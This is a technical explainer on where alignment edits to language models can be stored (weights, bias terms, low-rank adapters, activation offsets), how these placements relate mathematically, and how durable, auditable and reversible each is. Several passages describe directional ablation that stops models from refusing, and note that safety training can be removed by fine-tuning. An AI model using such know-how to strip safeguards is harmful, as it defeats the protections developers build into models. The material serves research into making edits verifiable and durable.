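# Storing behavior changes in bias terms, adapters, activations or weights

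## The parts of a language model that can hold a behavior change

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece. It computes these predictions using billions of stored numbers, called parameters, that training has set. Developers often want to change how a trained model behaves, for example to make it decline certain requests or give shorter answers. A change meant to bring the model's behavior closer to what its developers intend is an alignment edit.

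A behavior change can be stored in a model's weight matrices, the large tables of numbers used in most of the model's computation, or in its bias terms, short lists of constants added to the matrices' outputs. It can also be stored in a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the matrices, or in an activation offset, a fixed vector that software adds to the model's intermediate results while the model runs. A placement is the part of the model, or of the software that runs it, that stores the change. Two edits in different placements may produce the same answers but differ in how well they survive further training or how easily an inspector can check them. For an alignment edit, the practical question is which placements make it easiest to verify and hardest to undo by accident.

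### One token through one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), meaning that a vector (an ordered list) of 4,096 numbers represents each piece of text as it passes from layer to layer.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". For the last token, "is", the model looks up a row of 4,096 numbers in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Those numbers are the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream, so a vector added at layer 5 is still part of the sum at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it.

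The first half of a layer is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The layer rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query for "is" with the key of each token so far. The larger the product, the more that token's value counts in a weighted average, so a large product with "France" moves information about France to the position of "is". A fourth matrix, the output projection, turns the average into 4,096 numbers for the stream. Llama 3 8B runs 32 of these comparisons in parallel units called heads, each using vectors of 128 numbers. Every four heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices each output only 1,024 numbers.

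The second half of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Two matrices, gate and up, each expand a rescaled copy of the stream from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to gate's output and multiplies the result by up's output, number by number. A third matrix, down, shrinks the product back to 4,096 numbers, which are also added to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

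That makes seven matrices per layer, and each belongs to a linear layer, a component that takes an input vector h and returns

Wh + b

where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias term. The first part depends on the input. The second is the same for every token of every text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this expression as a common form for comparing ways to change a model. It matters later which of the matrices feed the residual stream directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the attention output and the MLP's down matrix, along with the token embedding. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices act only inside the layer.

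### Where each placement sits on that path

The most direct edit replaces numbers in W. Full fine-tuning does this through further training in which every parameter can change. A developer can also calculate the new numbers without training. For example, embedded steering, which Glass and colleagues study, calculates in advance what an operation on the activations would do and writes the result into the matrices. Either way, the new matrix replaces the old one in the model's files, and the changed numbers are not marked.

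A bias edit changes b in the same linear layer. It adds one vector to the layer's output, whatever the text is about.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves W unchanged and adds a term BAh to the layer's output, which becomes Wh + BAh + b. The matrix A reduces the input h to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands them to the full output size. At rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number and B multiplies a fixed vector by it, so the adapter can only shift the layer's output along one line. The distance and direction of the shift along that line vary from token to token. Developers can store the adapter in a separate file or merge it into the model by adding BA to W.

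An activation offset, also called a steering vector, is a vector added directly to a model's activations (its intermediate vectors) rather than inside a linear layer. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They added each vector to the residual stream at the end of its layer and kept all the original weights frozen. A developer can also compute an offset without training, by recording activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

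Weight and bias edits are stored in the model's own files, so anyone who copies the model also copies the edit. An activation offset may be stored in a small file, but it has no effect until the serving software (the program that loads the model and answers requests) adds it at the right layer and strength. An unmerged adapter is in between, because it is a separate file that common serving programs can load, but only if someone configures them to.

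Serving programs may not support very small adapters. For *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used vLLM, an open-source serving program that accepted only adapters of rank 4 or higher. Their updates were smaller, so during training they merged them into the model's weights to generate text and kept the adapter separate for the training step. The two versions gave slightly different numerical results, and the team had to correct for the mismatch.

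### Sizes in a model of 8 billion parameters

The published dimensions of Llama 3 8B fix the size of each placement. One offset per layer takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers.

A rank-1 adapter has one number per input and one per output of each matrix. The query and output matrices take 8,192 numbers each, the key and value matrices 5,120 each, and the three MLP matrices 18,432 each. The total is 81,920 per layer and 2,621,440 across all layers, which Morris and colleagues round up to 3 million. The size grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices has about 42 million numbers.

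Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's parameters. The seven matrices in each layer hold about 218 million parameters, or 7 billion over the 32 layers, and the embedding matrix and the final scoring matrix together add another billion.

| Placement | Numbers | Size at 2 bytes each | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation offset per layer | 131,072 | 0.26 MB | 0.0016% |
| A bias term on all seven matrices of each layer (Llama 3 8B has none) | 1,376,256 | 2.8 MB | 0.017% |
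| Rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices of each layer | 2,621,440 | 5.2 MB | 0.033% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8.03 billion | 16 GB | 100% |

These sizes on disk can be a poor guide to how much of the model a change alters and how much it affects the model's behavior. The rank-1 adapter for one query matrix has 8,192 numbers, but merging it can alter all 16.8 million entries of that matrix. Morris and colleagues brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy on a set of math word problems by training 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes.

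### Many current models have few or no bias terms

The bias row in the table is hypothetical, as it would be for many current models, which have no bias terms. Older transformers had them throughout. In BERT, Google's 2018 text-analysis model, the attention, MLP and normalization steps all have bias terms, which make up 0.08% to 0.09% of all parameters according to *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021). Developers later began to leave them out. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the practice to a 2022 report that large models train more stably without them, and names Llama and Gemma among the models that followed. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) tested the omission and found no loss in how well the model predicted text or in its accuracy on tasks it had not been trained for.

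Anyone can confirm that bias terms are absent by reading the short configuration file that comes with an open model (729 bytes in the 16.4 GB repository for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base). The configuration for a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, sets both "attention_bias" and "mlp_bias" to false. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces the same two settings for Llama-3.1-8B and for the Llama-3.2 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-2 models also have no bias terms, so *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) excludes them from its experiments on bias training.

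Qwen2 has biases on the query, key and value matrices. *The novelty exposed* (2026), which compares the library code of open models line by line, identifies them as what separates Qwen2 from Llama. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers removed these biases in Qwen3 and added a normalization of queries and keys to keep training stable. The configuration that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B sets "attention_bias" to false and has no entry for MLP biases.

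The newest models can still contain a few bias terms. Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, builds on the Qwen3.5 architecture. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives false as the default bias setting for Qwen3.5. But three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. PAIML's *Qwen3.5 Hybrid Attention Architecture* shows a small bias in the formula for how fast that summary fades. The seven-matrix count above would need adjusting for these layers.

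A developer who wants to store a constant vector in Llama must first add a place for it. They can either enable biases in the configuration and supply their values, or have the serving software add an offset. Enabling biases changes the architecture that every later user's software has to support.

Where biases exist, their values already matter to the model's performance. In Qwen2.5, the bias makes up so much of each key that *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) subtracts it before compressing the keys, because retrieval accuracy drops otherwise. An edit is added to these existing values, so an inspector needs the originals to see it. Qwen2.5's biases are on the query, key and value matrices, none of which writes to the residual stream.

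### Durability, auditability and reversibility

Durability is how much of a behavior change remains after the model is later modified. The model may be fine-tuned, which means training it further for an ordinary purpose such as answering customers' questions, or quantized, which means rounding each weight to a coarse grid so that it takes fewer bits to store. For example, the compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Hugging Face stores most of its weights at 4 bits, and any edit made to those weights before compression would have been rounded too.

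The definition refers to behavior because an intact edit is weak evidence that the behavior change has lasted. Glass and colleagues suppressed refusals in five models by editing the weights, then trained the models further. In one of their two training setups, many refusals returned even though the edited weights barely changed.

Auditability is how well an inspector can tell what a change does and whether it is in force. A placement can make one of these easy to check and the other hard. Suppose a company approves an offset vector meant to make its model admit uncertainty more often. The inspector needs to know whether the vector has other effects, such as making the model more reluctant to give medical information, and whether every server is running the approved vector at the approved layer and strength. An inspector could know the vector's effects thoroughly and still miss that a software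 update had stopped applying it. With full fine-tuning, it tends to be easier to confirm that the change is in force than to tell what it does. The inspector can compare the deployed file with the approved one, but the file holds billions of numbers that may all have changed, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues complained in 2021 that this makes it hard to reason about what fine-tuning did.

A behavior change is reversible if every stored number in the model can be restored to its exact value before the change. Recovering the old behavior is a weaker condition. In the experiments of Glass and colleagues, the models that resumed refusing still contained the edit, plus whatever the later training had added.

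A behavior change can be lost by accident or removed on purpose. Glass and colleagues trained their models on part of OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are explicit refusals. A developer might well choose this collection to make a model more helpful in general, without knowing that it works against an earlier edit.

Glass and colleagues note that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it for that purpose. An offset is even easier to remove, because an operator can just run the model without it. No placement protects an edit from someone who controls the whole model, so the comparison between placements is about how well edits survive ordinary handling.

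## How offsets, bias terms and weight updates are related mathematically

Xu and colleagues extend the expression for a linear layer, Wh + b, to cover changes to both of its parts:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here h′ is the layer's output after the edit. ΔW is a change to the weight matrix, Δb is a change to the bias term, and the numbers m₁ and m₂ set how strongly each change applies. Subtracting the original output, Wh + b, leaves what the edit adds:

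Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

Only the first term depends on the input. At full strength (m₁ = m₂ = 1), the placements look like this:

| Placement | Change to W | Change to b | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the layer | any matrix ΔW | any vector Δb | ΔWh + Δb |
| Low-rank adapter | BA | none | BAh |
| Bias edit | none | Δb | Δb |
| Activation offset v | none | v | v |

The last two rows differ only in the name of the vector. The formula covers a single linear layer, but a transformer has nonlinear steps between its linear layers, so whether two placements are interchangeable depends on where each one acts.

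### An offset on every token is a bias term

If the serving software adds a vector v to a linear layer's output, Wh + b, at every token, the result is Wh + (b + v). A developer can therefore store b + v as the new bias term and run the model without the extra software. An offset v added to the layer's input can also be stored in the bias, because W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv), so the new bias is b + Wv.

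*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) put this to use. The method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B along the line from their average on false answers to their average on true ones. With 48 heads shifted, the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Each shift then passes through the attention output projection, which is linear. However many heads in a layer take part, their shifts add up to one constant vector, and the paper gives the bias term that reproduces it:

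b = α Σ Q(σθ)

The sum runs over the selected heads. θ is a head's direction, σ is the spread of its activations along that direction, Q is the head's part of the output projection, and α is the overall strength. The team released a copy of LLaMA2-7B with the edit stored this way.

The same reasoning applies to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues added at the end of each layer. A Llama layer ends by adding the down matrix's output to the residual stream, so adding a vector v to that output has the same effect as adding v to the stream immediately afterwards. One offset per layer is therefore equivalent to a bias term on each layer's down matrix.

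*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that bias training usually acts before a component's output joins the residual stream, while a steering vector acts afterwards, so the two receive different training signals. The signals differ for a bias on the attention output and a steering vector added at the end of the layer, because the MLP reads the shifted stream in between. In a Llama layer, nothing comes between a bias on the MLP's down matrix and that steering vector, so their training signals are identical as well.

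Some models, such as Gemma 3, normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream (Wang, Engels et al., 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*). Normalization rescales each output to a standard size, so a constant bias added before it has an effect that varies from token to token. If the MLP produces (0.3, 0.4) for one token and (30, 40) for another, a bias of (0, 1) dominates the first normalized result and barely changes the second.

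A bias inside a layer is not equivalent to a fixed offset added to the residual stream. For example, a bias on the gate matrix passes through the MLP's nonlinear function, so it shifts the stream differently for each token.

A layer also adds its bias term b at every token position. Wang and colleagues trained some of their vectors for use only on the tokens of a code name, such as "City 12345", and others for use only on the last token before the model answers. No value of b can reproduce these offsets, so they have to stay in software that adds them only at the chosen tokens.

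### A rank-1 adapter is an offset with a variable strength

A rank-1 adapter adds a fixed vector, B, multiplied by a number, Ah, that depends on the input h. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) therefore describes the adapter as a steering vector whose weight varies with the input. A rank-r adapter adds r fixed vectors, each with its own input-dependent weight.

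A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the offset (0, 1) and the rank-1 update (0, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The update adds the first number of the input to the second number of the output.

| Input | Added by the offset | Added by the rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
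| (−1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The two edits have the same effect on the input (1, 2), so testing only that input would not distinguish them. The other rows show that the adapter's effect, unlike the offset's, can vary with the input. It can be larger for some inputs, zero for others, and in the opposite direction for others.

Trained adapters may use little of this freedom. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, using a rank-64 adapter on the down matrix of a single layer. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line, although the adapter had 64 directions available. Replacing the adapter with a constant vector reproduced some of the learned behavior, but less reliably. The diffusion-transformer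 paper, on image and video generators, found no detectable advantage for an adapter over constant vectors of the same total size.

A constant offset can change behavior differently from one text to another, because later layers can respond to it differently depending on the text. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still learned to act on the trigger, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the training task. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the queries in later attention layers, which then detect the trigger when it is present.

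### Folding the removal of a direction into the weights

Many alignment edits act on a direction in the residual stream instead of adding a fixed amount. Let d be a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. The product dᵀh measures how far an activation h extends along d, and d(dᵀh) is the part of h that lies along it. Subtracting this part removes the direction:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The subtraction is linear in h, and that is what makes embedded steering possible. A matrix that writes to the residual stream takes some input z and produces h = Wz. Substituting Wz for h gives

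h′ = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

so a developer can compute W − ddᵀW once, save it in place of W, and get the same output with no extra work at run time. Glass and colleagues add a strength a between 0 and 1. W − a ddᵀW weakens the direction, and W + a ddᵀW amplifies it.

For example, let d = (0, 1) and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (1, 2), W returns (5, 11). Removing d sets the bottom row of W to zero, and the output becomes (5, 0). Amplifying d with a = 0.5 multiplies the bottom row by 1.5, and the output becomes (5, 16.5).

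The change, ddᵀW, is a column (d) times a row (dᵀW), so it is a rank-1 update. Embedded steering is therefore equivalent to a merged rank-1 adapter with B = −ad and A = dᵀW. Unlike the A in an ordinary adapter, this one is not trained, because d and the original weights determine it.

If only one matrix is edited, other components that write to the residual stream can put the direction back. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which used the method to stop models refusing requests, therefore edits every matrix that writes to the stream and removes d from any output biases. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the same direction to edit each expert's matrix in GPT-OSS-20B, where every layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts. That paper treats the run-time and stored versions as interchangeable, but notes that they suit different threats,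 because the run-time version requires control of the running software while the stored version changes the model's files.

For complete removal, the two versions agree exactly, because removing a direction a second time does nothing. At other strengths, whether they agree depends on what the run-time version acts on. The equation above applies the operation once to each component's output. If the software instead amplifies the whole stream by 10% along d after each of 32 layers, the token embedding's contribution along d grows to about 21 times its original size, whereas the edited weights would raise it by 10% once. A strength tuned on the stream therefore cannot simply be copied into the matrices.

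Glass and colleagues point out another limit of amplification. It multiplies an activation's existing component along d, so if that component is zero, it stays zero. An offset can introduce a direction that was absent.

### Whether a constant offset can go into the weights

Glass and colleagues state that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into a model's weights, while Xu and colleagues describe it as a change to the bias term. The two statements are compatible if "weights" means only the weight matrices.

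A matrix update ΔW can replace an offset v only if ΔWh = v for every input h. Doubling h doubles ΔWh but leaves v unchanged, so no nonzero v can satisfy the equation for both inputs. Only the bias term b can supply a constant offset. Four of the five models that Glass and colleagues edited are Llama 3 or Qwen3 models, which have no bias terms to store such an offset.

The one exception is an offset applied before the first layer, which can be stored in the token embedding matrix even in a model without biases. Adding the offset v to every row of that matrix adds v to every token's starting vector.

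Some edits need both parts of the formula. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) discusses an operation that removes a direction and then adds back a fixed amount r along it:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh) + r

Removing a direction can be folded into the weight matrices, but adding the constant r requires a bias term. The constant can matter a good deal, because removal alone sets the value along that direction to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally uses. The paper reports that this made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. In a Llama model with no added biases, the later layers' matrices can store only the removal, so r has to come from the embedding or from run-time software.

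### Steering and fine-tuning compared to first order

The relations so far are exact. An exact match is much harder to find when fine-tuning changes several matrices at once with a nonlinear function between them, as it usually does. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares steering and fine-tuning to first order, keeping the effect of each small change and dropping the products of small changes. It defines steering as any change to the activations, including one that depends on the token, which is broader than an activation offset.

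Let h now be the input to the MLP. Write W_g, W_u and W_d for the gate, up and down matrices, φ for the nonlinear function and ⊙ for number-by-number multiplication. The MLP's output is W_d m, where the intermediate vector m is

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

If steering changes the input by Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

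(ΔW_d)m + W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The brackets have the same form, except that steering has W_gΔh and W_uΔh where fine-tuning has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. Fine-tuning also has the term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from the change to the down matrix and has no counterpart in the steering expression. If fine-tuning changed only the down matrix, this term would be the whole effect.

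Steering after the MLP avoids the problem because it can add (ΔW_d)m directly to the output. Even the matching terms correspond less closely than they appear to. To reproduce each one, a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h, and change with every token.

Adila and colleagues then argue for steering one step later, at the end of the whole layer, which they call the post-block output. This output contains the layer's original input and the attention output as well as the MLP's contribution. A steering adapter that reads only the MLP's output has no access to the first two. In a small Llama model running Winogrande, a test of pronoun reference, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's full output.

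Only steering that depends on its input has this advantage. In a Llama layer, adding a constant vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it at the end of the layer. In the extreme case where the MLP always returns zero, an adapter applied to the MLP output receives the same input for every token and can add only a constant, whereas an adapter at the end of the layer can still respond to the token.

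Moving to the later point can also lose something, because the MLP's output arrives there already mixed with the stream. Let Y hold the stream entering the MLP for a set of tokens, X the MLP's outputs for them, and A_p the linear map that a post-MLP adapter applies. The best linear map A at the end of the layer misses the adapter's effect by a relative squared error of

min ‖A(X + Y) − A_p X‖² / ‖A_p X‖² = Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

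The angles θᵢ compare how the mixed stream and the target effect vary across the tokens. The weights wᵢ, which sum to 1, give more importance to the target's larger patterns. If tokens that are similar in the mixed stream also need similar changes, the angles are small and little is lost.

### What each can express that the other cannot

Adila and colleagues also use a simplified layer to show why neither method can fully replace the other. The layer computes x + F(x), where x is the residual stream and F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Fine-tuning the down matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while linear steering at the end of the layer applies the same rescaling to both.

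Let x be a single number, let F(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose the desired output is the absolute value of x. For negative inputs F(x) is zero, so the fine-tuned layer still returns x, which has the wrong sign. The steered layer returns βx for negative inputs and 2βx for positive ones. It is correct for negative inputs only if β = −1, but then it returns −2x for positive inputs. Using both methods can give −x + 2F(x), which is correct for every x.

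The same example shows why this kind of steering is hard to store. The original stream x reaches the end of the layer by a direct path with no weight matrix, so an adapter that rescales x has no matrix to merge into. A constant offset at the same point can become a bias term, and an ordinary LoRA can merge into the matrix it modifies, but an input-dependent adapter on the stream has to remain a separate part of the running model.

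In practice it can come close to fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters at the end of every layer in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks. They report average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. When they instead trained a constant offset, a single vector per layer, average accuracy fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, with at most 0.003% of the parameters trained.

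Combining the weight update with the steering adapter worked less consistently than the theory might suggest. When trained together without restrictions, the two tended to learn the same directions. A version that forced them to write in perpendicular directions had the best accuracy in three of nine combinations of model and task and tied for the best in two.

### Where the equivalence fails

A first-order match holds only for small changes. The terms it drops grow with the square of the change, so doubling an edit roughly quadruples the error. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their link between weights and activations may not hold for large updates.

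Replacing an adapter with an offset introduces a second error, because a constant has to approximate an effect that varies with the input. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) works out both errors. It gives the adapter a strength s, so that each matrix becomes W + sΔW, and calculates the derivative of an activation with respect to s at s = 0. This derivative is a vector that differs between inputs, and its average over a sample of inputs is the closest constant offset in the least-squares sense.

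The first error depends on how much the activation's path bends as s increases, and the second on how much the starting direction varies between inputs. In the two-dimensional example the path is straight, so only the second error occurs. The rank-1 update added (0, 1) to one input and (0, 3) to the other, so adding their average, (0, 2), to both gives an error of 1 for each input. The bound on the average squared error is L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between inputs and Q measures how quickly the direction changes with the input. Here L = 2 and Q = 1, so the bound is 2, while the actual average squared error is 1.

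Kunda and colleagues measured how much of the effect is lost when offsets replace adapters in three models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained separate rank-8 adapters to make the models answer through elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, then tested the behaviors alone and in combination. The models showed the requested behavior 78.2% of the time on average when the adapters' updates were added together in the weights, and 42.6% of the time with offsets calculated from the same adapters. Ordinary offsets, computed by subtracting average activations, reached only 27.4%.

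Replacing a variable update with a constant does not explain all of the drop, because the weight updates covered every layer and the offsets acted at only one. But the drop varied by behavior in a way that fits the mathematics. Bullet points fell from 94.3% to 63.5%, while analogies fell from 74.2% to 20.2%. A model can use bullet points for almost any question, but an analogy has to suit the question, and a fixed vector contains no information about the question.

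## What bias terms and activation offsets can change

In several experiments, a constant vector changed behavior almost as effectively as full fine-tuning. The size of the gap depends on the task and on how the developer obtained the vector.

### Training bias terms

In 2021 Ben-Zaken and colleagues froze BERT's weight matrices and trained only its bias terms, plus a small final classifier for each task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT model averaged 84.2 this way and 84.1 with full fine-tuning. The amount of training data made a difference. Bias training scored higher than full fine-tuning, 91.7 to 90.7, on a paraphrase test with 3,700 training examples, but lower, 85.4 to 87.5, on a similar test with 364,000. The choice of parameters mattered too. When the team trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters in the smaller BERT instead of its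 bias terms, the average fell from 82.4 to 78.5.

Some attention biases are much more useful to train than others. In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) trained the value, query and key biases of the smaller BERT model separately, with little training data. The average GLUE score was 64.5 for the value bias, 57.8 for the query bias and 53.5 for the key bias.

The arithmetic of attention explains the order. Let q be a token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ the keys and values it reads, and aⱼ the attention weights, which come from the scores q·kⱼ and sum to 1. A value bias b passes straight through the weighted average:

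Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + b) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b

A key bias b changes each attention score from q·kⱼ to q·kⱼ + q·b. Because this adds the same amount to every score, and the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, the weights stay the same. A query bias b instead adds b·kⱼ, which varies from token to token. But attention often concentrates on a few tokens, and then a small change in the scores barely changes the weights.

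A value bias adds a constant offset to the residual stream, as the head shifts in *Inference-Time Intervention* do. In Llama 3 8B, a value bias could produce only some of the possible offsets, because the value matrix has 1,024 outputs and the stream has 4,096 dimensions.

In Llama and Qwen models, the key bias does not cancel exactly, because it is added before each key is rotated by an angle that depends on the token's position. The bias can therefore favor some distances between tokens over others. The key bias still did worst when Huang and colleagues added biases to LLaMA-2-7B, which has none of its own. Accuracy on a movie-review sentiment test was 94.9% with a trained value bias, 90.0% with a query bias and 68.0% with a key bias. A LoRA with 30 times as many parameters reached 95.6%.

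Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that the query biases and the biases of the MLP's first matrix changed most during training. However, Huang and colleagues got better accuracy from the value bias than from the query bias on every GLUE task. The attention bias that changes most therefore need not matter most, so auditing a bias edit by its size could mislead.

### Averaging activations

Offsets computed from contrasting prompts need no training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues use pairs of examples that do and do not show a behavior, such as factual and hallucinated answers. They compute the average difference in activations between the two and add it at every token after the user's prompt. Multiplying the offset by a negative number pushes the model away from the behavior.

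*Inference-Time Intervention* also uses averages, but applies them only to selected attention heads. To choose the heads, the team trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. The team then shifted only the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes.

Shifting activations along the directions that best separate true from false answers, which the probes had learned, worked poorly. It raised the share of true and informative answers only from 30.5% to 34.8%, while shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. Random directions gave 31.2%. The team tuned the strength of the shift separately for each kind of direction.

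When data are scarce, an offset can beat fine-tuning. The method reached its reported 43.5% using only 5% of the benchmark's questions, while full fine-tuning on the same share reached 36.1%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better than either, at 49.5%, and adding the offset to that prompt raised the score to 51.4%.

The published version of this edit, stored in bias terms, is very small. On Hugging Face, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* repackages it as 14 files of about 10 kB, one for each attention output it changes. In *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, likenneth's loading example for the original release turns on an option that lets a repository run its own code, so an inspector would need to check for such code as well as read the biases.

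Some methods combine selection with training. *LoFiT* (2024) first trains scaling factors to find the most useful attention heads, then trains an offset for each of those heads instead of computing it by averaging.

### Training offsets by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues trained their one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model attempted each math problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward only if it gave the correct answer inside a box. The team compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA, both trained with the same kind of reward. They used two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training and testing used the same dataset.

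| Model | Dataset | Before training | Full fine-tuning | One offset per layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
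| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

On GSM8K, the offsets matched full fine-tuning in one model and trailed it by 5 to 7 points in the other three. On MATH, they beat full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to training fewer parameters, which protects against overfitting.

The table doesn't support their claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap. In the three GSM8K cases, LoRA recovered between about half and five-sixths of the shortfall, and on MATH it left Llama-3.1-8B 3 points behind. The team tried only a narrow range of training settings, so some of these differences may come from the settings rather than the placement.

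The scores before training also need careful reading, because a correct answer counts as wrong if it isn't boxed. Llama-3.1-8B starts at about 1%, and part of its rise to 70% may come from learning to box its answers. A constant offset can easily produce this change, since the requirement is the same for every problem.

The vectors seem to contain little that is specific to their training problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8% on MATH with vectors trained on GSM8K, slightly more than the 22.1% it scored with vectors trained on MATH.

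### Fixed vectors in image and video generators

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* tests how much of an existing improvement constant vectors can reproduce. A diffusion transformer makes an image by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, predicting at each step how the image should change. Other developers had used reinforcement learning to improve these models at tasks like drawing requested words correctly or producing images that people prefer. For eight of the improved models, the study froze the original version and trained vectors to make its predictions match the improved model's, without using the reward.

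For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. They are the same for every prompt, random seed and token of the same type, but differ between layers, between image and text tokens, and between early and late steps. They also differ between the two runs of the model in each step, one with the prompt and one without it. The software has to select the right vector each time, which an ordinary bias term cannot do.

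The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. Simply averaging the activation differences between the improved and original models recovered much less of it, 12.2% to 79.0% in the image models.

Averaging failed in different ways on different tasks. On a score of human preference, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. They raised the score by 0.95, or by 1.23 after rescaling, while the fitted vectors raised it by 1.42. On the task of drawing requested words, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. When the researchers removed the component along the averaged vectors from the fitted ones, the remainder kept 96% of the gain. The largest average change in the activations can evidently be a poor guide to the change that improves the output.

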